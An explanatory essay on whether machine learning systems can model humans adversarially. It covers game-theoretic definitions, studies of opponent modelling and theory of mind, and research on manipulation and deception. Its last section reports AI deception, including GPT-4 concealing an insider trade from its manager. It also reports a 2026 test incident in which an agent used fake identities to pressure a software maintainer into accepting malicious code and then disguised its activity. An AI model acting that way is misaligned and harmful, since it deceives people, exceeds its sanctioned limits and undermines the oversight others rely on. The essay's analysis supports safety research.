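# Can current machine learning systems model humans adversarially, and what evidence would settle it?

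## What it means to model a human adversarially

Modelling a human adversarially means predicting how a person will respond and using that prediction against their interests. A poker player does this by raising the bet against an opponent who tends to fold when bets rise. A confidence trickster does it by picking the story that a particular victim is likely to believe. Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, now negotiate, sell and converse with people. Researchers disagree on whether these systems can model humans adversarially. Some hold, with low confidence, that present designs cannot. Others hold that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, already do or would after suitable training.

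This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions. A program small enough to run in a phone's web browser can learn a person's habits at rock-paper-scissors and win more rounds than it loses, so under a loose definition, current systems can clearly model humans adversarially. A strict definition requires a system to work out what a stranger believes, allow for the stranger's suspicions, and use all this to its advantage in open conversation. It is much less clear whether any current system can do that, and it helps to break the ability into parts before debating which systems have it.

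### A predictor, a search and an aim

The ability has three parts. A predictor estimates how a person will respond to each thing the system might do. A search compares the possible actions in the light of those estimates. An aim that conflicts with the person's own settles which responses count as good ones. In symbols, the system chooses the action

a* = argmax over a of E[ U(a, r) ], with r drawn from P(r | a, h)

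where a is an action (a move, a message, a price), r is the person's response, h is whatever the system knows about the person, P is the predicted distribution of responses, and U is the value of the outcome to the system. For every available action, the system weights each possible response by its probability, averages the values, and then takes the action with the highest average.

A system may have one of these parts and lack the rest. For example, a model that forecasts how people will answer a survey has a predictor but doesn't use it to choose actions. The parts also don't have to be separate pieces of software. A program that has learned by trial and error which messages get people to pay may make the same choices as the formula without ever computing P. The formula is therefore best read as a description of behaviour. We can test whether a system fits it by changing the facts about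 the person and checking whether the system's actions change in the direction that serves its objective.

Any hostility lies in U, not in the predictor or the search. A doctor who looks for the explanation most likely to get a patient to finish a course of antibiotics is maximising the same expression with a different U.

Adversarial modelling also overlaps with manipulation, but each can occur without the other. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence and leaves the person to weigh it. On that definition, sending the same lie to a million people is manipulation, even though it takes no model of any one of them. A program that has learned someone's habits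 at a game models that person adversarially without manipulating them.

### A worked example

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of most of the ideas. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose someone plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

A machine that always plays paper against this person wins the half of the rounds in which the person plays rock, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Always playing rock scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors scores 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Paper is therefore the *best response*, the action with the highest average score against this opponent's predicted behaviour.

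The machine could instead play each move a third of the time, at random. This is the game's *equilibrium strategy*, meaning that when both sides play it, neither can gain by changing alone. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that it is the game's only equilibrium. The machine would need no information about the person and would earn 0 on average whatever the person did, but it would give up the quarter-point it could earn from the person's habit.

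Always playing paper has no such protection. Once the person notices and switches to scissors, paper loses a full point every round, and each such round wipes out the expected gain of four earlier ones. *Exploitability* measures this danger. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, a study of a poker-playing program, define the exploitability of a strategy σ as

ε(σ) = v(BR(σ), σ) − v*

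where v(BR(σ), σ) is what an opponent earns by making the best possible reply to σ, and v* is what that opponent would earn at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors v* is 0. Always playing paper therefore has an exploitability of 1, and random play has 0. The person's own habit has an exploitability of 0.25, which is exactly what the machine was collecting.

Some compromises between the two extremes are much better than others. A machine that never plays scissors, and plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, keeps two thirds of the gain with only a third of the risk.

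| The machine's strategy | Average per round while the habit lasts | Average per round against the best counter-strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | +0.17 | −0.33 |

The risk would matter less if predictions were reliable. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives two reasons why they often are not: opponents change their play, and a small sample of anyone's moves is noisy. Someone who plays perfectly at random will show rock in at least ten of twenty rounds about 9% of the time. A machine that mistook this for a habit and played only paper would become fully exploitable without gaining any advantage.

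The example also shows why a winning score is poor evidence of modelling. A program that plays paper every round because of a bug would earn the same +0.25 against this person as a program that had studied the person's moves. Their scores would differ only if the opponent changed. Against someone who plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each, the program with a predictor switches to rock, while the faulty one keeps playing paper and loses 0.25 points a round on average.

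In richer games, even an equilibrium strategy can beat people by a wide margin without modelling them. A poker player can make bad moves, and the strategy profits from those mistakes no matter who makes them. Caen and colleagues point out that game programs have reached superhuman strength this way, with a fixed strategy that does not adapt to the opponent.

### Four grades

In the formula, h represents what the system knows about the person, which can vary widely. The ability to model a human adversarially has four grades, depending on what h includes.

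The lowest grade exploits habits common to most people, so h contains nothing about the individual. For example, people overplay rock. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* found this tendency again in people playing against a computer, and suggests that slightly overplaying paper might be sensible against any future opponent, though the advantage could only be short-lived. If a designer who knows this writes a program to favour paper, the designer has done all the modelling.

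A system reaches the next grade when it fits the action to one person. This can improve its results a lot, because people's habits differ. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors*, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) had 31 pairs of people play 480 games each. Rock was the favourite move of about 52% of the players, paper of 34% and scissors of 15%. A machine that favours paper against everyone would therefore target the wrong habit for nearly half the players. Moerel and colleagues also fitted a Markov chain, a simple statistical model that forecasts the next move from the preceding ones, to each player's record. It predicted most players' moves better than chance. Nobody in the experiment used the forecasts to play against them, so it demonstrates prediction without the search or the aim.

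Adapting during the interaction is harder, since h starts out almost empty and the person's behaviour may change. Crude methods work to some extent. *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents* describes an experiment in which the computer counted a player's last six choices and spent the next six rounds countering them in the same proportions. If the player had chosen four rocks, a paper and a scissors, the computer played four papers, a scissors and a rock, in random order. Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, used a slightly more capable opponent made of three perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. It predicted the player's next move from the last two moves on each side and adjusted itself after every round.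 The 298 players whom the researchers judged to be properly engaged finished an average of 15.4 rounds behind over a 300-round game.

That margin is real but small, about a twentieth of a point per round, compared with a quarter-point in the worked example. It also varied widely between players, with a standard deviation of 28.1, so a fair number must have come out ahead. Arai and colleagues explain how people kept the margin small. Players seemed to follow one simple rule for a few rounds and then abruptly switch to another, and these switches coincided with a sharp recovery against the program, because what it had just learned no longer applied.

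At the highest grade, the machine takes into account that the person is modelling it. The response r then depends on what the person expects a to be, so a machine that has been playing paper has to estimate whether the person has noticed. If so, the person will play scissors and the machine should play rock, unless the person has foreseen that too. Game theorists classify players by how far they carry this reasoning. A level-1 player predicts the opponent but assumes the opponent is not predicting back.

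*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with several language models in 300-round games against the same set of simple programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the people did. The researchers then searched automatically for short programs that would reproduce each player's choices. The programs for these three models tracked the opponent's habits in more detail than the program for humans did, but all of the programs were level-1. Wang and colleagues offer them as hypotheses that fit the data, not as accounts of what happens inside a model or a person's head. Since the opponents were programs, the result concerns opponent modelling in general more than the modelling of people. Still, it is a reason not to set a standard for adversarial modelling that ordinary people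 do not meet in the same game.

The grades do not strictly build on one another. A fraudster's standard letter may include a paragraph to calm the usual suspicions ("you may have heard of scams like this"), which takes into account the reader's model of the sender without any knowledge of the individual reader. The grades are mainly useful for comparing claims. Evidence that a system exploits a common bias does not bear on whether it can keep up with a person who is actively trying to mislead it, and failure to keep up does not cast doubt on the evidence that it exploits the bias.

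### Theory of mind

All the predictors so far work from records of behaviour. People can also explain and predict one another's behaviour from what they think the other person believes, wants and intends. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*.

In the classic test of theory of mind, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. The test is to predict where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because she falsely believes the marble is still there. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a rule of thumb such as "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the same answer without attributing any belief to Sally. They therefore distinguish associative theory of mind, a learned mapping from cues to behaviour, from causal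 theory of mind, an understanding of mental states as the causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind is their term for using causal understanding to plan how to change someone's mind.

The definition of adversarial modelling does not require a causal model. P(r | a, h) may come from a tally, from an association learned over millions of conversations, or from reasoning about beliefs, and the victim may be equally badly off in each case. But the source of the prediction should matter in unfamiliar situations, because a tally of someone's past moves is no help once the game changes. Moore and colleagues give the example of persuading someone to adopt a vegan diet, where it helps to know whether the person cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking. A persuader who knows this can work out which argument will move the person without having seen them respond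 to one. Sceptics about present systems usually doubt that they can predict people in unfamiliar situations, so the success of a tally at rock-paper-scissors does not answer them.

### Two distinctions about the machine

When a system fails to model people, the cause may lie in its architecture or its training. *Architecture* means the fixed computational design, such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, which uses all the earlier parts of a sequence to process the next. Training sets the network's many adjustable numbers. The same design can produce very different behaviour. For example, Caen and colleagues first trained a small transformer to imitate equilibrium play in a simplified form of poker, until it agreed with the equilibrium strategy on 96% of actions. At that stage it ignored who the opponent was. They then trained it to predict opponents'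 moves, and after that to shift towards the best response against whichever opponent it faced. The design stayed the same except for a wider input layer, which took in running statistics on the opponent, and any output layers the new tasks needed.

The network did not model its opponents after its first training, but it would have been wrong to conclude that transformers cannot do so. The claim that present architectures cannot model people adversarially is much stronger than the claim that present models do not, and a failed test of a released product is not enough to establish it. The software around a model can also affect the result. A chatbot may be bad at fitting its messages to one person only because it has no memory of earlier conversations.

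The other distinction is between *capability* and *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. It lists 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, competitiveness and Machiavellianism. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that between systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. This makes it harder to measure adversarial modelling in commercial chatbots, because developers train them to be helpful and honest. A chatbot that doesn't try to exploit the person it is talking to may be unable to, or may not be inclined to. To tell which, researchers use *elicitation*, meaning prompts, tools or further training that bring out the best performance a model is capable of.

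In nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its efficacy. Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, finance or health with each participant while pursuing a covert goal. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. They measured propensity by counting how often manipulative tactics appeared, and efficacy by comparing changes in participants' beliefs and actions with those of a group who had only read information cards. How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs and actions changed.

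So the presence or absence of manipulative tactics in a transcript does not show whether a model is good at influencing people. The efficacy measure is also limited as evidence of adversarial modeling, because it counts any change of mind, including one produced by an honest argument. A model can cause such a change without predicting anything about the person.

### Why the answer matters

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urges the AI safety field to put more effort into advanced systems that do not model people at all. Its main argument is that the more a system knows about human judgement, the less independent a check human judgement provides. If a system designs a transit network for a new city and knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to human inspectors probably is good, because the system could not have aimed for their approval. If the system has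 a model of the inspectors, the design may be good, or it may only be the sort of thing they approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to the exam score of a student who has practised on past papers. The score is still evidence of how well the student knows the subject, but it becomes weaker evidence as it rises.

Their other main worry is error. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they write. A system that predicts people accurately in order to serve them already has the formula's predictor and search, so a mistake in its aim is enough to make it work against them. Their example is a plus sign where there should have been a minus. A system built to solve abstract puzzles could have the same mistake, but it would have far less capability to use against anyone.

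These arguments concern what would follow if a system had a good model of people, but they don't establish which systems have one. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that training on human text and video was much more likely to produce human models than training in an artificial environment. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human text. If they still cannot use what they learn against a particular person, people who review their work can place a fair amount of trust in their own approval of it. If they can, that approval is weaker evidence, and reviewers need checks that do not depend on human judgement, such as a proof that a computer can verify or a measurement of how the transit network performs.

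Designing a system to avoid the problem is also hard, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede. Most useful tasks are done for people, and it is hard to specify a transit network, for example, without saying something about passengers. Even a set of abstract puzzles carries some information about whoever composed it. Since any useful system is likely to pick up some knowledge of people, its designers' intentions are a poor guide to whether it can model people adversarially, and researchers have to test for that ability.

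## The case that present systems lack the ability

Some sceptics argue that language models lack the ability to model humans adversarially because nothing in their training rewarded them for developing it. Others argue that the models' architecture rules the ability out, so no training would produce it.

Ankit Maloo argues for the training version in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* (2026). Maloo builds AI agents with reinforcement learning, which trains them by trial, error and reward.

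### A message to Priya

Maloo's main example is a message from someone three weeks into a new job who needs Priya, the overloaded lead designer, to review some mockups. ChatGPT drafts a polite request asking her to "take a look" when she has a moment, "no rush." A friend who works in finance thinks it is perfect. A colleague with three years at the company advises against sending it, because Priya sorts requests by urgency and "no rush" will put this one at the bottom. "Take a look" is also too vague, since she can't tell whether it means ten minutes or two hours. The colleague suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday and naming the problem that is holding up the work.

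Maloo thinks ChatGPT and the friend made the same mistake by judging the message as a piece of writing, while the colleague worked out what Priya would do when she read it. He traces the model's mistake to its training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. The raters see only the answer and never learn whether Priya replied. A negotiator who gives away too much in an email suffers the consequences later and learns from them, but raters may score a model highly for the same email because it is polite.

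Maloo argues that the text models learn from doesn't fill the gap either, because it records people's moves but leaves out most of the reasoning behind them. When an investor publishes a thesis, readers don't see how much money is at stake, how the investor timed the purchases to avoid revealing the plan, or what the investor would do if the thesis failed. A model can therefore learn to write like an investor from such documents without learning how investors make decisions.

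The argument about training is plausible, but the example supports it only weakly. The colleague had watched Priya for three years, while ChatGPT knew almost nothing about her. In the formula for adversarial modelling, this is a difference in h, what the predictor knows about the person. The colleague's message may therefore have been better because of better information, not better modelling. A fair test would be to tell ChatGPT how Priya handles her inbox and see whether its draft improves. The friend in finance, who presumably can model people, made the same mistake without that information.

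Priya isn't an adversary, either. The essay's editor, who writes as Swyx, dissents in a footnote, arguing that collaborative and adversarial situations do not differ functionally in their need for theory of mind. Kumar and Garrabrant assume the same overlap between serving people and exploiting them when they worry about a misplaced minus sign. But the overlap may be incomplete, because cooperative partners rarely conceal what they want or change their behaviour to mislead someone. A model that has only worked with them would have had little practice with people who do.

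### The four steps

Maloo lists four things that a model must do reliably to hold its own against an opponent:

1. Detect that the situation is strategic, even if it looks polite or cooperative.
2. Identify the people or systems involved and what each of them wants.
3. Simulate how they will interpret the model's signals and adapt after its move.
4. Choose an action that stays good across their plausible reactions.

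He thinks good prompting can get a model through steps 2 to 4. The obstacle is step 1, because models have no default way of telling a cooperative task from one that only looks cooperative.

This concedes a lot. A model that fails only at step 1 can carry out the other three steps when asked, so it has the capability and lacks only the propensity to model an opponent unprompted. It could still be dangerous if a fraudster told it at the outset that the recipient is a target. But Maloo then partly withdraws the concession. He argues that even a model that recognises a contest lacks the necessary causal knowledge, because that knowledge lies in outcomes nobody wrote down. On his account, such a model can produce text that resembles strategic reasoning, but its predictions will be poor. The sceptical case depends much more on this second claim than on step 1.

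Maloo also argues that models are easy for opponents to read. A model told to bargain aggressively will do so in the same way throughout, and the other side can discover the pattern by proposing a deadline or making an extreme offer. A skilled human negotiator would notice the probing and start giving misleading signals. Maloo contrasts such models with Pluribus, Meta's poker program, which calculated how it would act with every possible hand and balanced its bets so that opponents could learn little from them.

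Pluribus sets a high standard for being hard to read, but a system can be hard to read without being able to read other people. Random play at rock-paper-scissors, for example, is unpredictable but takes no account of the opponent. A system with an obvious pattern can still exploit people who aren't looking for one. Language models probably do register what an opponent is doing, since three of the models that Wang and colleagues studied seemed to track their opponents' habits more closely than people did. The models showed no sign of allowing for an opponent who was also predicting them, which fits Maloo's account, but the people showed no sign of it either.

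### Why Maloo doubts that greater intelligence would help

Maloo argues that better models will not solve this problem, because larger networks, more data and longer chains of reasoning would leave the same feedback missing. He divides tasks into chess-like ones, where everything needed to find the best move is in view, and poker-like ones, where other people hold private information and respond to what the player does. This distinction is separate from difficulty, since proving a theorem is hard but chess-like, while negotiating a salary is easy but poker-like. A model's achievements in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about whether Maloo is right.

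He extends the point to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He thinks they have learned social life as a chain of words, in which "sorry" leads to "forgiven", rather than as a matter of conflicting incentives. But he blames this mostly on their training data. He proposes training models to deal with self-interested agents that probe and adapt, and rewarding the models for results such as getting the review or keeping their leverage. He admits that this is difficult in practice because nobody knows whether an email was right until the negotiation closes.

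### Evidence from games

Maloo reports no experiments of his own, but several groups have found gaps like the one he describes. In *Position*, which argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B Chat, an open model from Meta, predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time. Yet it scored 0.86 points a round below the best possible score, compared with 1 point below for random play and 0.08 below for a simple program that learned from a table of past moves. Llama 2 therefore showed a good deal of what Riemer and colleagues call *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict others, but very little *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them.

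When the researchers told a later model, Llama 3 70B, what the opponent was about to play, it still fell 0.24 points a round short, so prediction was not the whole problem.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside the networks for the cause of the poor play. They trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to read estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, from the internal activity of three open models. In four of five comparisons, these estimates were more accurate than the models' stated answers. But the models made poor use of them, since choosing the best action given the decoded estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. The estimates also gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds.

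The most recent of these experiments, reported in *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), included a more capable model, GPT-5.4. The experiment used a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, in which the seeker wins by matching the hider's choice. The opponents were programs that learned as they played, so the researchers knew exactly what each program believed at every moment. GPT-5.4 chose the best available action 66.7% of the time, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the opponent's true beliefs. In a separate test, it had to infer the beliefs from the record of play, and its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Their mean squared error (the average of the squared differences from the truth) was 0.027, against 0.013 for the constant guess.

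This is good evidence for a moderate form of Maloo's claim, that GPT-5.4 could use knowledge of an opponent but did not reliably obtain it. The test with supplied beliefs had only 54 decisions in each condition, and the opponents' beliefs were probabilities generated by an algorithm. People's beliefs about money, illness or their families are very different, and a model has read so much about those that it might infer them well even if it fails at hide-and-seek.

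### The architectural version

The architectural version of the case starts from how developers deploy models. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), they train a model, freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers set in training), evaluate it and release it. The weights don't change as people use the model, so every interaction starts fresh. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because the model loses whatever it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends.

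Transformers are also limited in how much computation they can do for each token, which is a word or part of a word. They produce text one token at a time, and for each token, information passes once through a fixed number of layers, from earlier layers to later ones. A chain of inferences with more steps than the network has layers does not fit into a single pass.

These facts matter for adversarial modelling because a person who is trying not to be read keeps changing. Whoever is modelling them has to keep revising the picture, with each revision building on the last. A human con artist can do this over weeks by learning. A frozen model has to reconstruct its picture from the transcript at every token, in a fixed number of steps, and loses it when the conversation ends. If this is too little for the task, better training won't help, because training changes the values of the weights but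 doesn't add layers or make the weights change during use.

Few people seem to defend this argument in full. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, comes closest by defending one of its premises. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that a model with frozen weights cannot imitate a learner whose weights change over millions of steps. He doesn't think notes or a longer context (the text a model can take in at once) can substitute for those changes. He argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert. One commenter on the post makes a more general claim, that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments by which networks learn), however long the context and however the model was trained. Others reply that a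 model can escape this limit by writing its reasoning down and reading it back.

Neither Byrnes nor this commenter discusses exploiting people, and Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. One of his examples counts against the architectural version of the argument. He thinks models are good at imitating "Joe today", and Joe after a month of learning some introductory mathematics, but bad at imitating the process by which Joe changes over that month. Cheating Joe requires predicting him as he is now, so Byrnes's limit would matter only if the contest required the model to form concepts far from anything in its training.

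Better-known figures disagree about how serious it is that present systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, regard it as a major gap. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Their disagreement is about AI progress in general, so citing any of them for the view that transformers can't model people adversarially would be a mistake.

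One reader of Maloo's essay in the newsletter Latent Space asked whether the fix was more training on game-theory scenarios or a fundamentally different architecture. Someone replied that they doubted next-token prediction would scale to the internal models of the world that the task requires. But next-token prediction is a training objective, so this is not a claim that the transformer is at fault.

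### Where the two versions part

Both versions explain why present models fail, so more failures of the same kind can't show which is right. They differ on what dedicated training would do. Suppose a developer trained a transformer on the outcomes of many thousands of negotiations with opponents who probe and adapt, then froze its weights and had it negotiate with strangers.

| Possible result | Training version | Architectural version |
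|---|---|---|
| A released model told to bargain hard does so predictably | Expected | Expected |
| A model trained on outcomes and then frozen adapts to strangers who resist being read | Expected | Ruled out |
| That model adapts only if its weights keep changing during use | Not expected | Expected |

The test should use opponents the model wasn't trained against, as well as frozen weights. Riemer and colleagues doubt that models can reliably adapt to new partners without continual training of their weights, which sounds like the architectural version of the argument. They also grant that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning would solve the simple games in their paper. These claims are compatible because a model fine-tuned against someone who always plays rock could succeed by always playing paper, and would then be unable to adapt to the next opponent.

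Xie and colleagues ran a closer test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After they fine-tuned it on examples of good moves, its average score as seeker against one of the learning programs rose from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match. Against GPT-5.4, an opponent absent from its training, it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider. The training improved the moves without producing reliable belief tracking. A model fine-tuned on similar examples still reported the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant guess would have.

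Another of their experiments gives more support to the training version. They trained two copies of the small model to forecast opponents' moves. During training, one copy always received a description of the opponent, while the other received it only half the time and otherwise had to rely on the record of play. When both had to forecast from the record alone, the second copy's error was about 32% lower. The weights were frozen during the test, so the change in training had improved what the same design could infer about an opponent. However, the forecasts got worse against the simplest of the three learning programs. These results come from a small model facing programs of familiar types, so they do not show whether a larger model could do the same with people.

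### Why the view warrants only low confidence

Maloo writes that language models are at "a permanent handicap". The evidence doesn't support that much confidence in either version, mainly because a failed test can have many causes other than a missing ability.

A poorly chosen prompt can make a model seem much less able than it is. When Riemer and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B only for its next move in rock-paper-scissors, it fell 0.44 points a round short of the best play. When they asked it to reason first and showed it three examples of good reasoning, the shortfall dropped to 0.12. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate, the second prompt nearly tripled the shortfall. Xie and colleagues also got mixed results from an answer format that asked for a prediction before the move. It raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against one program by 9 points a match, but lowered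 an older model's score against another program by about 32.

Readers often can't tell how hard researchers tried to get a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

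The same audit shows how quickly results go out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. In papers that gave their testing dates, the gap was 3.52 points. Just over half of all the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit did not cover studies of opponent modelling, but the same problem occurs there. Xie and colleagues published their results on GPT-5.4 in October 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro had been available since at least May.

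Gringras and Salahshoor stress that an old result isn't necessarily wrong, and newer models may fail in the same way. Riemer and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. It fell only 0.07 points short against an opponent that always made the same move, slightly better than the table-based program, so it had overcome the failure that the paper uses as its opening example. But when the opponent's moves depended on the model's own previous ones, it fell 0.91 points short, barely better than chance. This harder task is closer to what adversarial modelling requires.

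A model may also have an ability that its behaviour doesn't show. Sobotka and colleagues found accurate internal estimates that no one could have detected just by watching the models play or asking them what they believed. This complicates the sceptical case. The models did play badly, but if much of the information is already inside the network, the problem may be that they don't act on it. Further training might fix that, though Sobotka and colleagues don't establish that it would.

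Finally, researchers have no agreed measure of the ability, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Llama 2 predicted an unchanging opponent well but played badly against it. The DeepSeek model played almost perfectly against the same kind of opponent but predicted its moves correctly only 64% of the time. Riemer and colleagues would judge a model by its play, whereas Xie and colleagues score payoffs, forecasts and belief tracking separately because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Belief tracking is the hardest to score when the opponent is a person. Experimenters can look up a program's beliefs, which are numbers, but they have to ask a person, and the question may make that person wary.

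## The case that models already do it, and whether their deception shows it

People who think current systems can already model humans adversarially often cite deception. A lie works only if the listener comes to believe something false, so lying on purpose seems to require some idea of what the listener believes and how a given sentence will change that belief. Researchers have repeatedly observed language models deceiving people, sometimes without being told to.

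### The argument from deception

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To deceive someone on purpose is to choose an action because of the false belief it will produce, and because of what the person will do as a result.
2. Choosing actions in that way, against the person's interests, is adversarial modelling.
3. Some present models deceive people on purpose.
4. Therefore some present models can model people adversarially.

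The second premise follows from the definition, since a liar predicts that the message will cause a belief and that the belief will cause the response. The argument is also easier to establish than the sceptical one, because one clear case refutes the claim that current systems cannot do something, however many games they lose.

Most of the dispute is about the words "on purpose" in the third premise. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give those words a testable meaning. They call deception strategic when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. They call it behavioural when the misleading output is only a side effect of training.

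A model can make the same false claim with or without aiming to influence what the user believes. One paper gives the example of a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have seen mixed evidence but agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. The model chooses the claim for its effect on the user's beliefs only in the last case.

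Shi and colleagues think several documented cases of deception by models are strategic. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, planned betrayals of its allies. GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The excuse was well chosen because poor eyesight is an innocent reason to need such help.

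### Two early tests

Thilo Hagendorff's *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024) tested models on false-belief tasks, which resemble the story of Sally and her marble, and on tasks solved by deceiving someone. Newer models did much better than earlier ones on both. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a critique of research on deception in language models, Shkolnikov (2026) points out that the prompts gave the models a lot of help by describing the situation, stating what the other party knew, and setting a goal that only deception would achieve.

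In a task of this kind, the model might be told that it wants to keep a jewel from a thief, who doesn't know which of two boxes holds it and is about to ask. A model that names the empty box has used the thief's ignorance to work out a misleading answer. That is part of adversarial modelling, but the model did not have to infer the thief's ignorance, because the task stated it. The same difference between using beliefs and inferring them appeared in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek games.

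Hagendorff also removed the explicit goal from some prompts and tried to elicit deception with text meant to make the model more Machiavellian, and deceptive answers became more common. How often the models deceived therefore depended heavily on the surrounding text, which makes it hard to say what they would do in an ordinary conversation.

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn left more for the model to work out. GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated company. In Shkolnikov's later, reworded version of the scenario, messages report a weak quarter, a lack of promising low-risk trades and a coming market downturn. A colleague then passes on confidential news of a merger and adds that management would not approve of trading on it.

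GPT-4 made the trade and then avoided disclosing the tip when it reported to its manager, though nobody had instructed it to lie. This fits the argument from deception better than Hagendorff's tasks do, because the prompt did not say that the manager's ignorance was useful. But GPT-4 was playing a role that the researchers had written, and the manager was fictional. How often it made the trade also varied greatly with its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging the behaviour.

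### The 2026 incident

In July 2026, models tried to deceive real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous activity.

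In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. It also messaged people directly. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)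 adds that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an honest mistake and pretended to fix them. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Taken at face value, this behaviour reaches the higher grades of adversarial modelling. Researching the maintainers is a way to learn about particular people. Changing course after a challenge is adaptation during the interaction, and disguising earlier activity only makes sense if the agent is allowing for what others suspect. The agent also had to find these tactics itself, since AISI stresses that nobody instructed it to deceive and that the deception arose as a by-product of pursuing the task.

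The attempt failed, however. A human maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. We can't infer from one failed deception how accurately the model predicted anyone's reactions, because success also depends on how careful the target is.

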